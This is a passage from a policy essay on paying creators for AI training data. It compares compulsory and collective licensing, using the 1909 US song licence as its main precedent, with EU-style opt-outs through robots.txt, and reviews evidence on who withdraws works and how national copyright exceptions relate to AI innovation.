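The remedies that worked against music piracy would work less well for AI training. Spotify won listeners back by selling them access to the songs they had been pirating. A training fee would compensate a novelist for sales lost to AI-written romances, but it would not win back the readers who prefer them. YouTube's Content ID can pay the right owner because it matches a video to a particular recording, whereas a model's answer usually draws on many works and matches none of them. Enforcement should be easier than it was against file sharing, however, because a few large companies, which copyright owners can easily identify, train most of the leading models.

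The number of new works a training fee would bring depends on who receives it. If the fee raised expected pay by 2 per cent and creators responded as Indian film producers did, the number of new works would rise by 1 to 1.4 per cent. If they responded as Hollywood did, it would rise by 0.1 per cent. A fee that goes mainly to established stars would probably have an effect closer to the Hollywood figure, because most of them would have made their work anyway.

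## Compulsory and collective licences in practice

Under a compulsory licence, a public body sets the fee and decides who receives it, instead of leaving both to bargaining. The United States has had such a licence for songs since 1909. Once a song is on the market, any record company may make its own recording of it without the songwriter's consent, as long as it pays a fee that the government sets.

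### Player pianos and the fear of a monopoly

A player piano plays itself from a paper roll, in which punched holes determine the notes. Early in the twentieth century, manufacturers sold rolls of popular songs without paying the composers. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1908, in *White-Smith v. Apollo*. It held that a roll was part of a machine and not a copy of the music, and left any remedy to Congress.

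Members of Congress at first meant to give composers an exclusive right over rolls and records, but hearings changed their minds, as the House Committee on Patents explained in *The House Report on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909). One leading manufacturer had signed contracts with more than 80 music publishers for the mechanical rights to all the music they owned or might acquire, for at least 35 years. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) identifies the firm as Aeolian. The contracts had value only if the law covered piano rolls, so the manufacturer had also agreed to arrange a test case, which became the suit against Apollo. A second set of contracts would take effect if Congress, rather than the courts, granted the right.

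An exclusive right would therefore have given one company control of much of the country's popular music. The committee thought that composers might suffer as much as the public, because a composer with only one possible customer has little bargaining power. As a compromise, Congress let composers keep a song off rolls and records altogether, but once a composer had allowed one company to reproduce it, any other company could do the same for 2 cents a copy.

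Negotiated licences for AI training carry a similar risk. If a rich developer bought exclusive rights to enough newspaper and book archives, its rivals could not train comparable models at any price. A compulsory licence prevents this because every developer gets the same works on the same terms. Non-exclusive deals are less risky, although a price that a large company can afford may still keep a small one out.

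### How the licence works

In *Statement of Marybeth Peters* (2004), the then head of the US Copyright Office explained the modern rules to Congress. The licence covers recordings for private listening and becomes available only after the owner has authorised a first release in the United States. A musician may adapt a song's style but not change its basic melody or character. The licence applies to the song, not to existing recordings of it, so a singer can release a new version of a hit without asking the songwriter, but a company can't use the licence to reissue the original record.

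Nearly all companies make a private deal with the song's publisher rather than use the formal procedure for a compulsory licence, which requires notice to the owner and monthly accounts. The statutory rate acts as a ceiling on these deals, since no company will agree to pay more than it would under the compulsory licence.

William Blaisdell, a Copyright Office economist, described how this worked in a 1958 study, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published in *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). Record companies generally paid somewhat less than the ceiling, and publishers occasionally waived the fee to get a song recorded by a star. A very popular song might appear in 15 or 20 competing versions. Film studios could not use the licence and had to negotiate. They paid from $500 to $20,000 for a song, depending on factors such as the film's budget and the song's place in it, and a flat fee cannot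 reflect such differences in value.

Twenty versions of one song is wide access, but Blaisdell's study is descriptive and does not measure how many of those versions existed because of the licence. Every American song was under the same rule, so he had no comparison group. Publishers also had a reason to allow many versions, since they earned royalties on each one. Blaisdell assumed that without the licence, publishers would have chosen whatever mix of price and number of recordings earned them the most, which for some songs would have meant an exclusive deal.

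Econometric studies of related questions suggest that easier reuse spreads music more widely. Peukert cites research finding that musical works are performed and distributed more once their copyright ends, and that sampling a song increases sales of the original. But the first finding concerns music that is free to use, and the second mostly concerns uses that owners had agreed to, so neither isolates the effect of letting people use music for a fixed fee without the owner's consent.

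### Two cents for 68 years

Congress wrote the 2-cent fee into the statute, and it stayed the same until 1 January 1978. The consumer price index published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis rose from 27 in 1909 to 182.1 in 1977. Prices had therefore reached 6.7 times their 1909 level, and the fee had lost 85 per cent of its real value.

| Year | Fee per copy | Fee needed to match 2 cents in 1909 | Value of the fee in 1909 money |
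|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2 cents | 2 cents | 2.00 cents |
| 1920 | 2 cents | 4.5 cents | 0.90 cents |
| 1958 | 2 cents | 6.4 cents | 0.62 cents |
| 1977 | 2 cents | 13.5 cents | 0.30 cents |
| 1978 | 2.75 cents | 14.5 cents | 0.38 cents |
| 2026 | 13.1 cents | 74.2 cents | 0.35 cents |

The 85 per cent figure measures the fall in the ceiling, and songwriters' actual losses were probably smaller. In the 1950s record companies were already paying less than 2 cents for most songs. They considered about 50 compositions for each one they recorded, so competition among songwriters probably held down the price of an ordinary song more than the law did. The ceiling mattered most for likely hits, whose publishers could have charged more or sold an exclusive right. It must have mattered for more songs by 1977, because prices had doubled again since Blaisdell wrote.

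Songwriters also had income that the ceiling did not limit. Blaisdell estimated that in 1956 they received $4.75 million in recording fees and about $12.2 million for public performances, mostly on radio and television, for which collecting societies negotiated the price. If Congress had doubled the ceiling and record companies had doubled their payments, songwriters' combined income from the two sources would have risen by 28 per cent. That could have led to a noticeable number of new songs, but we can't test this without a count of songs written under a higher fee, and none exists.

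When the head of the Copyright Office proposed ending the compulsory licence in 1961, music publishers and composers opposed him, according to Peters, because they had built their business around it. They asked for a higher fee instead. Congress raised the fee to 2.75 cents, or half a cent per minute for longer songs, as the statute reprinted in Justia's *Sec. 115* shows. That was about a fifth of the 1909 fee adjusted for inflation.

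### Who sets the fee now

Three Copyright Royalty Judges now set the fees for American compulsory licences. They serve six-year terms, and one of them must know economics, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Recent Announcements* (2026). They must estimate what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed. That price is hard to observe for songs, because the statutory fee influences every private deal. A fee for AI training would have the same problem once the licence existed, so the best evidence of a market price would be deals that developers and publishers made beforehand.

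The fee for discs and downloads now follows inflation. The judges adjust a base of 12 cents for the rise in consumer prices since November 2022. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025) gives the 2026 fee as 12 × 324.800 ÷ 298.012, or 13.1 cents. The fee for 2027 will be 13.6 cents, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). Indexing stops inflation from slowly eroding the fee's real value again, but it also preserves whatever level the fee starts from. A body with the power to raise a fee does not always use it, and this fee stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022.

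The judges are now considering the period from 2028 to 2032. In July 2026 they published a proposed settlement that would keep the current rules for discs and downloads. The Songwriters Guild of America objected in August in its *Objection to Proposed Subpart B Settlement* (2026). In October Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google filed their own proposals for streaming, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026).

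Such cases can run late. Internet radio stations play recordings under a separate compulsory licence. The Copyright Royalty Board should have settled their fees for 2026 to 2030 by January 2026, but its calendar still listed closing arguments for 13 February. An AI developer under a similar licence could keep training in the meantime but would not know how much it owed.

### When the user can walk away

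Users can avoid a compulsory fee by not using the works it covers. In 2014 Spain passed a law that made news aggregators, websites that list headlines with links, pay publishers a fee. Google closed its Spanish news service instead of paying. Studies by Calzada and Gil and by Athey and colleagues, cited by Peukert, found that visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8 to 14 per cent. Publishers that would have appeared for free, because the links brought them readers, could not legally waive the fee. Google News returned in 2022, after a new law let publishers negotiate for themselves.

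German publishers also gained a right to payment, but they could waive it, and Google listed only those that did. Peukert reports that visits to outlets that opted in rose by 8 per cent, but Calzada and Gil's own abstract gives the 8 per cent as a fall in visits to the outlets of Axel Springer, a large publisher that had opted out. On either account, a listing was worth more to those publishers than the payment they gave up.

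The case for an unwaivable fee is that a freelance writer with little bargaining power may otherwise have to sign it away to a publisher. How much harm the fee does depends on how easily the company that owes it can leave the market. Google carried no advertising on its Spanish news pages, so it lost little by closing them. An AI developer could avoid a fee on training by training in another country. A fee on sales would be harder to avoid, because the developer would have to give up its customers in the country that charges the fee.

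Training also differs from a news link because it sends the publisher no readers, so if a developer stopped training on a country's works, publishers there would lose only the licence fee. The country's AI users might lose more, particularly in a small language such as Norwegian, where training on publishers' text improved models on many tasks.

### Paying without counting, and licensing people who never joined

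Nobody can count the songs people copy at home, so many European countries charge a private-copying levy, a small fee on the sale of recorders, blank discs or phones. Collecting societies share out the money using sales figures and surveys. The United States has a narrower version. IP Carrier's *Compulsory License and AI Copyright* (2026) mentions that Congress put a levy on blank digital media in 1992. The levy also covered digital audio recorders but not computers, which soon became the usual way to copy music, so it raised little. A levy on AI would need to define what it covers broadly enough to still apply when developers change how they build their systems.

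The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that opposes restrictions on training, points out in the *ICLE Comments to the UK Intellectual Property Office Copyright and AI Consultation* that some owners will never join a voluntary licensing society. A developer that buys the society's licence still has no right to use those owners' works. Independent creators are the most likely to be missing.

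Nordic countries use extended collective licences. A society that represents many of the authors in a field negotiates an agreement with a broadcaster or library, and the law extends the agreement to authors who never joined. Those authors can claim payment and can usually withdraw their works. Norway's National Library has used such an agreement to put most of the country's twentieth-century books online for readers in Norway. Because the parties negotiate the price instead of a public body setting it, it is less likely to stay unchanged for decades.

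The method depends on a society that can credibly represent most authors in a field. Novelists and songwriters have one in many countries, but people who post recipes, product reviews or answers to programming questions do not. An extended licence for AI training could therefore cover books, music and news better than the open web. The right to withdraw would make the collection less complete, though most authors would stay in if Norwegian-style agreements are a guide.

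The think tank also warns that a mandatory pool could become a monopoly seller. A fee set by a public body would prevent the pool from charging a monopoly price, but developers would still have no other seller if the pool was slow or badly run.

### What collection costs and who gets the money

Peukert estimates that European collecting societies spend an average of 10.1 per cent of their income on administration. He looked for accounts from 163 societies and found usable figures for 19, most of them large music and photocopying societies in western Europe. Film, visual art and newspapers are barely represented. The societies also define their costs differently, and those that publish clear accounts may be better run than the rest. The figure is a reasonable guess for an established music society, but not for a new society licensing web content.

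A collecting society's administrative costs depend heavily on what it has to monitor. In 1956 the agent that collected most American recording fees kept no more than 3.5 per cent. ASCAP, the largest society for public performances, spent 18 per cent of its revenue on administration, and its rival BMI spent 40 per cent, according to figures in Blaisdell's study. Record companies already knew how many discs they had sold, whereas ASCAP and BMI had to deal with thousands of radio stations, restaurants and hotels. AI training lies somewhere between the two, because it would be cheap to collect the money, most of it from a handful of companies, but expensive to distribute it among the millions of people with a claim.

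The amount that reaches songwriters is small for other reasons too. Americans spent about $325 million on records in 1956. Blaisdell's estimates trace that money as follows:

| 1956 | Amount | Share of retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales of records | $325 million | 100% |
| Received by record companies | $150 million | 46% |
| Paid to performers | $19.5 million | 6% |
| Kept by music publishers | $4.75 million | 1.5% |
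| Paid to songwriters | $4.75 million | 1.5% |

Songwriters usually gave half of each fee to their publisher, and co-writers split the rest. At today's rate of 13.1 cents per download, an equal split with the publisher leaves about 6.6 cents for the writers. Four writers sharing that equally would each get about 1.6 cents, or $164 for every 10,000 downloads. A society must also identify and pay each additional writer.

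The money is also unevenly distributed. Three music publishers on ASCAP's board had performance income of $1.8 million, $1.4 million and $1.3 million in the late 1950s. Their combined income equals nearly half of what ASCAP paid all of its more than one thousand publishers in 1956. Ruth Towse, an economist who has studied artists' incomes for decades, argues that royalties generally make a few stars rich and leave most creators with little. A society that distributes training fees by past sales would reproduce this pattern and, judging by the Hollywood figures, extra money for stars leads to few new works.

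A licensing scheme also needs a rule for the fees owed on orphan works. When a new American body took over licensing songs for streaming in 2021, the streaming services gave it $424 million in fees that they could not match to owners. One alternative is the rule in the 1976 copyright law's recording licence, which let owners claim fees only for copies made after the Copyright Office's public records identified them. Applied to AI, that rule would avoid a large unclaimed fund and give owners a reason to register, but it would also deny fees to owners who had never heard of the register.

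### Compulsory licences for patents

Patents offer evidence on how a compulsory licence affects the creation of new things, a question the song licence cannot answer. During the First World War, the US government seized German-owned patents and licensed them to American firms, much as it later did with German science books. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared narrow fields of chemistry where firms had received such licences with similar fields where they had not. American inventors patented about 20 per cent more in the licensed fields.

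The gain in patents came partly from practice, as firms learned to make dyes they had previously imported. AI developers learn from text in a different way, so the percentage does not carry over to them. Baten, Bianchi and Moser's later finding about the patent owners is more useful. German firms whose patents the Americans had licensed went on to patent more, and they seem to have been responding to new competitors. A large chemical company can respond that way because its other products pay for its research, but a freelance illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator may not be able to.

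### Proposals for AI training

India has come closest to proposing a version of the song licence for AI. In December 2025 a committee under its commerce ministry published a working paper for public comment. Under the proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue once they sold the resulting product. A government-appointed body would set the percentage, and a single organisation would collect the money. Inflation would not erode a share of revenue as it eroded the 2-cent fee, and charging developers only once a product earned money would help small ones.

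In Europe, the legal scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed charging providers of generative AI systems a levy and paying it to collecting societies, which could use it to support human authors and artists. This would avoid the need to trace the money to particular works. Nicola Lucchi's 2025 study for the European Parliament also argued that creators should be paid for the use of their works in training. Peukert, also writing for the Parliament, recommended a compulsory licence.

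In 2026 the European Parliament called for creators to be compensated and allowed to opt out of training, as Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. The call does not change the law, because EU legislation normally has to start with a proposal from the European Commission. It also differs from a compulsory licence because creators could refuse. This would give them more bargaining power, but developers would lose access to some existing works.

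Luo and colleagues model how paying photographers for AI training would affect a platform such as Shutterstock, which sells their pictures alongside images generated by AI trained on them. Without this payment, photographers stay only if they can still sell pictures. The platform needs their pictures for its AI, so it keeps the price of their work low enough to attract buyers. Once photographers earn a share of the AI revenue, they stay even if they sell nothing, and the platform can raise the price of their pictures to steer customers to AI images. In this model, payment makes photographers better off but consumers worse off.

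The mechanism works only if photographers can take their pictures with them when they leave the platform. A developer that has already copied the open web has much less reason to keep creators' own sales alive, so the argument applies better to platforms than to general-purpose models. Still, a fee can keep creators supplying data without keeping their work in front of an audience.

### Dividing a pool that no one can trace

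An AI developer cannot list the works behind an answer the way a radio station can list the songs it played, so a pool of licence fees for AI training needs another rule for dividing the money.

Owners of works that duplicate each other would earn nothing under the most natural rule, which pays each owner the value a model would lose without their work. If two newspapers report the same election and having the result in the training data makes a model worth $10 million more, neither newspaper would receive any of the $10 million, because the other would still supply the result.

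Economists' standard solution is the Shapley value, which credits each source with the average amount it adds across every possible order of adding the sources. With the two newspapers, whichever comes first adds $10 million and the other adds nothing, so each averages $5 million, and the payments add up to the whole value. An exact calculation needs the value of a model trained on each possible combination of sources. With 20 sources there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and training even one leading model is very expensive.

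A cruder version would be feasible. The fund could divide works into four groups, such as news, books, music and images, and test each of the 16 combinations on small models. It could then share each group's money among individual works by a simpler measure. However, small models may benefit from different works than large ones, as the tests with pirated books suggested.

Every simple way of dividing the fund has a flaw. If it pays the same for each work, people will register huge numbers of worthless ones, many of them written by AI. Payment by length would reward padding. Sales and library loans are harder to fake, but they favour authors who already earn the most. They would also undervalue obscure books, which contributed more to a model's knowledge than bestsellers did. Luo and colleagues compare equal sharing with sharing by contribution to quality. When creators' data differ in usefulness,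 equal sharing keeps weaker creators in the scheme, while sharing by contribution may pay them too little to stay.

Whether a fund pays for old works or only new ones matters even more for how many new works are made. Suppose developers pay $1 billion a year and administration takes 10.1 per cent, leaving $899 million. Dividing this equally among the 5 billion captioned images in one large web collection would pay 18 cents an image, which is too little to change anyone's plans and might be less than the cost of sending it. If the fund instead paid only for works published that year, and a million qualified, each would receive $899. A novelist expecting $50,000 in royalties would then earn 1.8 per cent more. If novelists responded as Indian film producers did, they would write about 1 per cent more books.

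Owners of older works would object that developers had used their work without paying, and some of them live on old royalties while they write. A fund could partly answer this objection by paying for works from the past five or ten years. Each extra year would bring in more people who need the income but reduce the payment an author could expect for the next book.

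## Opt-outs and text-mining exceptions in practice

Under an opt-out rule, developers may train on any work whose owner has not objected, and they pay nobody. The rule therefore doesn't need the fee, register of owners or method of dividing the money that a compulsory licence requires. The European Union adopted an opt-out rule in 2019, before most people had heard of generative AI. Researchers have since measured who objects and what material their objections remove from the training data.

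### What the European rule requires

Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. For works on the internet, the opt-out has to be machine-readable, meaning that software can recognise it unaided. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. But research institutions that train AI models routinely shift away from Article 3, according to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026). One likely reason is that companies can also use an openly released model, which makes it risky to defend the training as purely scientific.

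Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content (Kochetkov 2025, *Who Owns the Knowledge?*). Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to publish the summary. The duties apply wherever the company trained the model, although Cooper and colleagues describe the EU's claim to regulate training abroad as legally doubtful.

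A German case shows how easily a copyright owner can object in the wrong form. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiles image datasets for AI training, for downloading one of his pictures. The first Hamburg court to hear the case suggested that an objection in a website's terms of service would probably count. In December 2025 the appeal court held that Kneschke's opt-out was invalid because it was not machine-readable (Westphal and Preiss, 2025, *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules*). According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2*, the wording did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to work out whether it covered that use. Today's language models could do so easily, but a fixed signal takes less computation to check across billions of pages and leaves less room for dispute.

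### How an owner objects

The most common signal is robots.txt, a text file that a website's operator places at the site's root. It lists crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and states which parts of the site each may visit. OpenAI uses a crawler called GPTBot to collect training data and another, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for its search results. A newspaper can therefore block GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot. If the file has rules for a named crawler, that crawler follows them instead of the general rules.

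| Tool | Where the objection is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One file for the whole website | Only the site's operator can change it |
| Page tags and file metadata | In the page or the file itself | Few sites use them, and copying can strip them out |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | In a file on the site, a page or a work's metadata | Low adoption |
| Registry | On a list that another organisation keeps | Works only if developers consult it |
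| Content Signals and similar extensions | In extra lines in robots.txt that separate search from training | New, and dependent on crawlers reading them |

These tools mostly apply to a location rather than a work. An illustrator can block crawlers from her own site, but not from a fan's blog that has reposted her drawings. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that no owner can find every copy or keep up with every new AI system. They work for Sony, which owns a great deal of music and film, but anyone whose work circulates widely faces the same difficulty.

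Competing standards add to the burden. The European Commission consulted from December 2025 to January 2026 on which opt-out protocols are technically workable, so that copyright owners and developers could rely on the same ones.

A robots.txt file is also only a request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that studies in 2025 showed the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, obeyed it. But Hutiri and colleagues cite research finding that many crawlers seldom check the file and that some pose as crawlers the site admits. They also cite a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset of images and captions.

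A website's text may end up in training data even if crawlers obey its opt-out. Suppose the site blocks GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT to read it. The page's text then appears in that person's chat, and may enter the training data if the company trains on chats.

### Why an opt-out comes too late for a trained model

Training spreads a novel's influence across billions of numbers in the model and mixes it with the influence of everything else in the dataset, so there is no file to delete. Removing the novel from the dataset affects only models trained afterwards. The reliable way to undo its influence on an existing model is to retrain from the start without it, which is very expensive. Hutiri and colleagues add that developers train new models on text and images produced by older ones, so a work can keep influencing models after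 its owner has become untraceable.

Copies made before a website opts out can also remain in datasets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled web addresses from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text. By August 2025, websites were blocking Common Crawl from the pages that had supplied more than 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024.

An opt-out made now mainly withholds new works and has little effect on those that developers have already copied. This favours established companies. A developer that copied a newspaper's archive in 2021 still has it, while a newcomer that respects the opt-out must do without the archive or look for an older public copy.

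### Who opted out of the LAION images

LAION's largest collection, LAION-5B, lists about 5 billion captioned images from the web. In *AI needs better data than the law allows*, Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025) found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of them, or fewer than 500,000, were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. A developer using only these images would have to discard almost the whole collection.

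Peukert reports from the same study that about 2% of rightsholders had opted out of training and about 0.07% had opted in. If a million people each owned one picture and behaved this way, developers would have 980,000 pictures under an opt-out rule, 1,400 times the 700 they would have under an opt-in rule.

The opt-in figure counts only owners who volunteered their work for free, so it doesn't predict how many would sell a licence. A decent offer would attract more, though the developer would still have to reach them.

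Almost 98 per cent of owners did neither, and the small sums at stake help to explain why. Before administrative costs, a fund of $1 billion a year would pay 20 cents per image in a collection this size. An amateur with 50 photographs would receive $10 a year, which hardly justifies an hour spent reading about registries. An agency with 100 million photographs would receive $20 million and could submit them all as one list. Opt-outs come mostly from a small number of owners, such as stock-photography websites. Because one agency can withdraw millions of pictures, the share of images withdrawn may be quite different from the share of owners who object.

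An earlier opt-out scheme followed the same pattern. In 2022 the startup Spawning began letting artists withdraw their images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. By the deadline in March 2023, 80 million images had been withdrawn, about 3 per cent of the total, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Only a little over 40,000 requests came directly through Spawning's website. Most of the images were evidently withdrawn through platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock, and in some cases the platform had excluded them by default, without the artist making a decision.

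Silence is poor evidence of consent for the same reason. The British government's consultation on AI and copyright received over 11,500 responses. Kochetkov reports that 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the opt-out rule the government preferred. People who answer consultations usually feel strongly, so this isn't a fair sample of owners either. But the contrast with the 2 per cent who opted out of LAION suggests that many people who dislike the use of their work never register an objection.

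### Websites closing to AI crawlers

News publishers and other large sites have objected far more often than the owners of images. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would respect robots.txt, and blocking began to rise soon afterwards. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind widely used training collections. They found that restrictions increased rapidly over 2023 and 2024 and that OpenAI's crawlers were the most restricted, according to the summary in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026).

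Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. They also looked up 3,668 news outlets that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check had assessed for accuracy.

| Websites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| Top 100,000 | 13.4% |
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Shopping sites in the top million | 4.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
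| News outlets with mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low accuracy | 3.7% |

About 4 per cent of the top million websites blocked Google's search crawler, a share that had been stable since 2023. The increase in blocking was therefore a reaction to AI, not to crawlers in general.

Site owners have a reason to treat AI crawlers differently from search crawlers, which bring them far more visitors for each page collected. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for each visitor that Google sent to a website. OpenAI's crawler collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000, according to Cloudflare data in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries more than 16 per cent of internet traffic on behalf of websites, began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Between then and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as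 blocked traditional search crawlers.

Cloudflare's change reversed the default without any change in the law. If a hosting company blocks crawlers unless its customer chooses to allow them, a site whose owner does nothing is closed to them, as it would be under an opt-in rule. Article 4 gives copyright owners the right to object, so it is debatable whether a setting the owner never chose validly reserves the owner's rights. Either way, the block keeps the crawler from copying the page.

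Sites that want publicity have rarely blocked AI training crawlers. On 7 October 2026 Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies. Only 18 (3.2 per cent) blocked any training crawler, and 82 per cent did not mention AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, but their count is simple and they published the data. These companies' pages are mostly marketing and documentation, which they would like an AI model to repeat, whereas a newspaper sells the content of its pages.

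### How withdrawals skew the remaining data

If owners withdrew works at random, a 10 per cent loss would hardly matter to a developer with billions of pages, but the loss is more serious when the withdrawn works differ from the rest. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 news sites, half with high factual accuracy and half with low. If they block at the rates in the table, 223 accurate sites and about 481 inaccurate ones remain. The collection shrinks by 30 per cent, and the share of accurate sites falls from 50 to 32 per cent.

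According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable news sites kept adding new AI crawlers to their robots.txt files between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation sites mostly did not. The gap between the two groups may therefore have been widening.

Actual training data has changed in the direction the example suggests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. The share of text from news sources with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. Much else about the web changed in those five years, so blocking may not account for the whole decline. They found no fall in educational quality. The share of text that scored well on an automated measure of educational value rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards.

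Developers can partly correct the skew by giving the remaining accurate sites more weight. That works for facts that many sites report, but it can't restore a local investigation that only one newspaper published. Fan and colleagues found the same division in their experiments, with losses in biomedicine but hardly any in general knowledge.

An opt-in rule would probably skew the data more than an opt-out. A collection missing 2 per cent of its images still resembles the original, even if the missing ones are all stock photographs, but the 0.07 per cent whose owners volunteer them may resemble it very little. Shcherbakov and colleagues found that selecting images by licence severely biased the data, and concluded that an opt-out can distort it less than requiring permission in advance.

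### Consent without payment

The strongest practical argument for an opt-out is that developers do not have to pay to search for owners, so they can use orphan works, which make up about 13 per cent of the in-copyright books in the EU, according to figures Peukert cites. Finding the owners and clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the work. An opt-out also lets people who object on principle keep their work out of AI training, whereas a compulsory licence would pay them without letting them refuse.

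Owners can also use an opt-out to bargain. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *How to opt out your images from use in AI training* that blocking crawlers can signal that a publisher wants payment. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, a pattern the researchers attribute to licensing agreements. American publishers also have leverage from lawsuits over fair use, so opt-outs may not be the only reason they secured these agreements.

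The main objection to opt-outs is that they remove works from training without paying anyone. For this reason, Peukert ranks them below even an exception that allows training without payment. Neither rule funds new works, but the exception at least keeps existing works available for training.

The objection is too strong for large publishers, because some of them have refused access and then sold it. For them the opt-out rule works much like a negotiated licence, with the same drawback that developers without an agreement are shut out. The objection applies better to small owners. If a recipe writer blocks GPTBot, OpenAI will not offer to pay her, because her site alone makes no noticeable difference to a model. She gains control over her recipes but no income, and developers lose a source. An organisation that bargained for thousands of such sites could get a price for them, but it would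 need many of the same institutions as a collecting society.

### The rules in Britain, Japan and Singapore

Rosati (2025) notes in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* that most countries have passed no new legislation on text and data mining. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not widen it, but required ministers to assess the economic effects of policy options and report to Parliament by 18 March 2026. In December 2025 the government listed four options: leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in all cases, a broad exception without an opt-out, and an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. It had previously favoured the last option, which 3 per cent of respondents supported.

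Japan and Singapore are more permissive. Japan lets developers copy works for data mining and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the content. Singapore has a broad fair use provision and an exception for computational data analysis, which sets conditions on how developers obtain the works. Neither country gives owners a general opt-out like the European one. In *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, an analysis for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Douzenis rates Singapore's rules as the clearest and most flexible among seven Asia-Pacific economies and warns that litigation and policy debate could make Japan's less certain.

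### Do permissive countries innovate more?

The first large comparison of countries, *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021), covers academic research before generative AI. It uses 18,441 articles on data mining from 42 large economies between 1993 and 2014. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of a country's research output where the law required researchers to get copyright owners' consent, after adjusting for income, population and access to broadband.

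Measuring data mining as a share of research is sensible, because a country that does more research of every kind will not score higher. Handke and colleagues also found that where data mining required consent, a stronger rule of law was associated with less of it. If copyright was holding researchers back, it should have done so most where people obey the law. National wealth explains this pattern less easily, since rich countries tend to have both reliable courts and advanced research. However, the study measures how much research used data mining, not whether science as a whole advanced faster.

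In his 2025 conference paper, *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, Peukert makes a similar comparison for AI between countries with broader and narrower copyright exceptions. Summarising both studies for the European Parliament, he writes that countries with text-mining or similar exceptions have about 0.5 per cent faster growth in research output, patents and new ventures. He gives much larger figures in an article for the think tank CEPA, where he writes that permissive countries produce 38 per cent more AI patents and 32 per cent more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones.

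One set of figures measures a gap in growth and the other a gap in level. A 38 per cent gap takes about 65 years to open if growth is half a percentage point faster per year, or about five and a half years if it is half a point faster per month. Unless the growth figure is monthly, most of the difference in patents must have existed before AI training became an issue.

Neither figure shows that exceptions cause innovation. Peukert's regressions control for income, population and research spending, but he acknowledges that it is difficult to separate copyright from other differences between countries. The permissive group includes the United States, which also has the largest technology companies, deep venture-capital markets and many of the leading universities. Causation may also run the other way, since a country with a strong AI industry has more companies lobbying for an exception. And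 a developer can train a model in one country and file the patent in another, so a patent count may not reflect the law where the training took place.

The classification is also questionable. Peukert puts Britain in the most permissive group with the United States and Japan, although Britain has no text-mining exception for companies training commercial models. Its many AI startups are therefore counted as evidence in favour of permissive rules, even though they do not operate under such rules.

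Douzenis's comparison of seven economies adds little independent support. Singapore has flexible rules and a strong AI sector, while Australia has the least flexible rules and a modest record in advanced AI research. But Singapore also has more favourable investment and infrastructure, and seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors from those of the rules. Douzenis also cites Peukert's figures of 38 and 32 per cent as evidence, so the two sources should not be counted as separate confirmations.

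A better test would follow the same countries before and after they adopted an exception. The 2019 directive makes this possible because EU members wrote it into national law at different times, some of them years late. Researchers could compare AI startups in the early countries with those in the late ones. Results from after November 2022 would be the hardest to interpret, because the release of ChatGPT that month set off a boom in AI investment that did not reach every country equally.

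## Fair use rulings and the prices paid for training data

Peukert counts the United States among the permissive countries, but Congress has never passed an exception for AI training. Developers there rely on fair use, and the first rulings on generative AI came only in June 2025, two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

### Harm to the market, and a circular argument

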